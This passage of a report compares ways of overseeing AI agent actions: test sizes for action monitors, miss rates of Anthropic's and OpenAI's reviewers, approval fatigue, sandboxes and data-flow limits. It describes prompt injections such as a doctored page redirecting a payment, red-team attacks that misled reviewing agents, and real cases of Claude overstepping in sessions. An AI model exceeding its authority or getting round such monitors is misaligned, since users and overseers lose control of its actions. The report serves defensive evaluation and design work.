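| Miss rate below 1% on all 20 types at once, no misses | 597 | 11,940 |

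The last row is larger because each separate test has up to a 5% chance of passing a defence that isn't good enough. Over 20 tests, at least one such mistake is quite likely. The no-miss rule also often fails good defences. A defence with a true miss rate of 0.5% would miss at least one of 299 examples, and so fail, 78% of the time.

Spreading 300 examples over all 20 types gives only 15 per type. If the defence catches all 300, its average miss rate is probably below 1%, but its miss rate for any one type could still be as high as 18%. Published tests are often this small. With ReDiR, none of the 15 attacks in Notion succeeded against the Qwen agent, but the true success rate could still be as high as 18%.

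A pooled score can hide a weaker action type in practice too. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, tested an agent that reviews the actions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer blocked 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When they included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They say that when the reviewer allowed these added cases, it was mostly because the harm was not serious enough, and they often agreed.

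Finding the examples may be harder than running the tests. Anthropic had 52 real cases of overstepping, because Claude had to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone had to notice and label it. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and the classifier missed 5.7% of those. Artificial examples are easy to produce in bulk, but a defence may do better on them than on real mistakes.

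Tests on single actions aren't enough either. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guards for agents that operate a desktop computer, and its best guard judged 79.9% of 324 individual actions correctly. But when that guard checked an agent's actions during 45 full tasks, the number completed unsafely fell only from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%), and the number completed safely didn't change. Full tasks take much longer to build and run than single judgements, so requiring 300 full tasks per action type would be a lot of work.

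### Asking a person to approve

A developer can avoid some of this testing by having a person approve the riskiest actions, but people can't pay enough attention to many prompts. Trębacz and colleagues give a typical breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 needed no approval because they stayed within a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can change or connect to). Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. A reviewing agent checked them instead, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials, so only 3 cases reached the user.

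A person who spent 10 seconds on each of the 720 prompts would take two hours to find the seven actions that the reviewing agent denied.

People also approve nearly all permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, and OpenAI's reviewing agent approved 99%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The post with the 97% figure also describes an experiment that gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

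The gap may be smaller in real work, because the testers weren't using their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also ran the experiment to support a product decision. But it is hard to dismiss the drop in refusals within sessions, from about 17% of dangerous commands early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is an argument for asking users to approve only rare and serious types of action, so that they still read the prompts. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual actions, so they do look harder at some requests. However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous payment.

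Approval by type can also become too broad. Codex users can approve a type of action for a whole session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a computer can do. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, often one just as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals switched off altogether.

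### What current products ask about

Developers already treat some action types differently. The next table summarises the rules for the two coding agents, along with those in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*.

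| Product | Purchases | Email and messages | Files and shell commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (browser and apps) | Asks before a payment or booking in the browser | May ask, depending on the user's settings | May ask before changing or deleting a file |
| Claude in Chrome | Forbidden in every mode | Asks in manual mode; a classifier decides in automatic mode | Permanent deletion forbidden; asks before downloads |
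| Gemini in Chrome | May hand the final step to the user | Aims to ask before sending | – |
| Mistral's Work agent | – | Asks before sending | Asks before changing or deleting anything in a connected tool |
| Claude Code (automatic mode) | – | – | A classifier reviews shell commands |
| Codex | – | – | Free inside the sandbox; needs approval outside it |

Purchases get the strictest treatment in the browser products, but the rules differ. In ChatGPT, the user must confirm a payment even on a website they have already allowed, because site access and approval of an action are separate permissions. Claude in Chrome doesn't make purchases even when the user has turned off all approvals. The guide doesn't specify whether software or Claude's training enforces this ban. If only training does, the ban could fail in the same ways as other trained behaviour.

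Some agents ask permission for a type of website or a whole task instead of for each action. SecurityWeek reports that Chrome's agent asks before it opens banking or medical sites and before it signs in with a saved password. Google says Gemini Spark, another of its agents, asks once before each task that involves browsing. This means fewer prompts, but the user has to agree before seeing the individual steps.

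### Limits outside the model

Sandboxes, permissions and limits on data flow don't depend on the model detecting danger. If software blocks all writing outside one folder, a shell command can't delete files elsewhere, regardless of why the model issued it or how an attacker worded the request. These controls don't have to carry over from one kind of request to another because they restrict what actions can do.

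By default, the Codex sandbox lets the agent read files, edit one chosen part of the file system and run local commands, with no network access. Automatic review keeps these limits in place and, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, changes only who decides on actions that already need approval.

In the toner errand, a sandbox like this would let the agent search the stock file but block the other three steps, because the supplier's website, the payment service and the email server are all outside it. Someone has to allow access to each one, and the sandbox can't control what happens there. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since every new capability needs its own configuration and any network access breaks the isolation.

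Limits on data flow restrict where the agent can send information it has read. Google explains that Chrome keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Data from sites on the first list can go only to sites on the second. If the supplier's page contained an instruction to send the company's stock file to an unlisted website, the browser would block the transfer even if the agent tried to follow the instruction.

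Chrome keeps web content away from the step that chooses the sites, so a malicious page can't add itself to the list. It also uses an isolated model called the User Alignment Critic, which Google Cloud describes as partly inspired by CaMeL, an earlier Google DeepMind project. The critic is another model making judgements, so it would need testing like any other monitor.

The table shows what someone has to set up for each step of the toner errand, and what remains undecided.

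| Step | Limit outside the model | What someone must specify | What the limit can't settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shell command | Sandbox | Folders, network access, protected files | Whether a change inside the folder is correct |
| Web page | Lists of sites to read and to act on | Which sites the task needs | Whether a form on an allowed site is safe to submit |
| Payment | Card with a spending limit | Amount, payee, period | Whether anyone wanted this purchase |
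| Email | List of allowed recipients | Addresses or domains | Whether the recipient should see this content |

Payments illustrate the last column. Financial companies now offer cards that authorize an agent for a single transaction or a recurring budget, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) reports. But an agent can stay within the limit and still make a purchase it had no authority to make, such as buying toner when the office manager had asked only for the price.

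Rules written for one tool can also fail on another without raising an error. One example in the Strands Agents documentation removes US social security numbers from outgoing email by searching the part of the tool call named "body". If a different email tool named that part "content", the rule would find nothing to remove, and the numbers would be sent. A developer who swaps email tools therefore has to check every such rule, which is still much less work than collecting 300 unsafe emails.

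### Shared or separate oversight

The best argument for a shared monitor is that it can trace an attack from one action type to another, as when a doctored web page redirects the toner payment. A payment monitor given only the payee and the amount may miss the attack because it can't compare the payment with the user's request, as a monitor with a record of the whole errand can.

Shared monitors also appear to work across some action types. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the browser agent uses the same approval mechanism as Claude Code. In tests with attacks by professional red-teamers (people hired to break a system's defences), 3.8% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without added safeguards. None succeeded with the classifier and the probes that scan web pages. The tests don't separate the classifier's effect from the probes' effect,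 and Anthropic may have adjusted the mechanism for browsing.

Repairing a shared monitor can also benefit oversight of several types of action at once. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the Claude Code classifier, and Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

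Those new misses are a hidden drawback of sharing a monitor. Any change to a shared monitor could weaken it on any action type, so a careful developer would repeat the whole test, which takes about 6,000 unsafe examples for 20 types. Changing a separate payment monitor requires retesting with only the 300 payment examples. Separate monitors also contain failures better. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewing agent into approving commands, and a similar trick that works on a shared monitor might work for every action type.

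Separate settings are easier to justify than separate monitors. Alarm thresholds often need resetting for a new action type, and only the user or operator can say which payees or folders the agent may use. Anthropic's classifier already uses the same instructions for everyone when judging an action, but lets each organisation list its trusted systems and add its own rules. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Clearer permissions for each action type might prevent this mistake, but more training on harmful actions probably wouldn't.

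Developers can also test less where mistakes are easy to reverse. Suppose 5 of 20 action types, such as payments and email, can do permanent harm. Testing those 5 for a miss rate below 1% and the other 15 for one below 10% would take about 1,930 unsafe examples, instead of 6,000 to test all 20 at the 1% level. This works only if developers sort the types correctly. A shell command that deletes files without a backup, for example, needs the 1% test.
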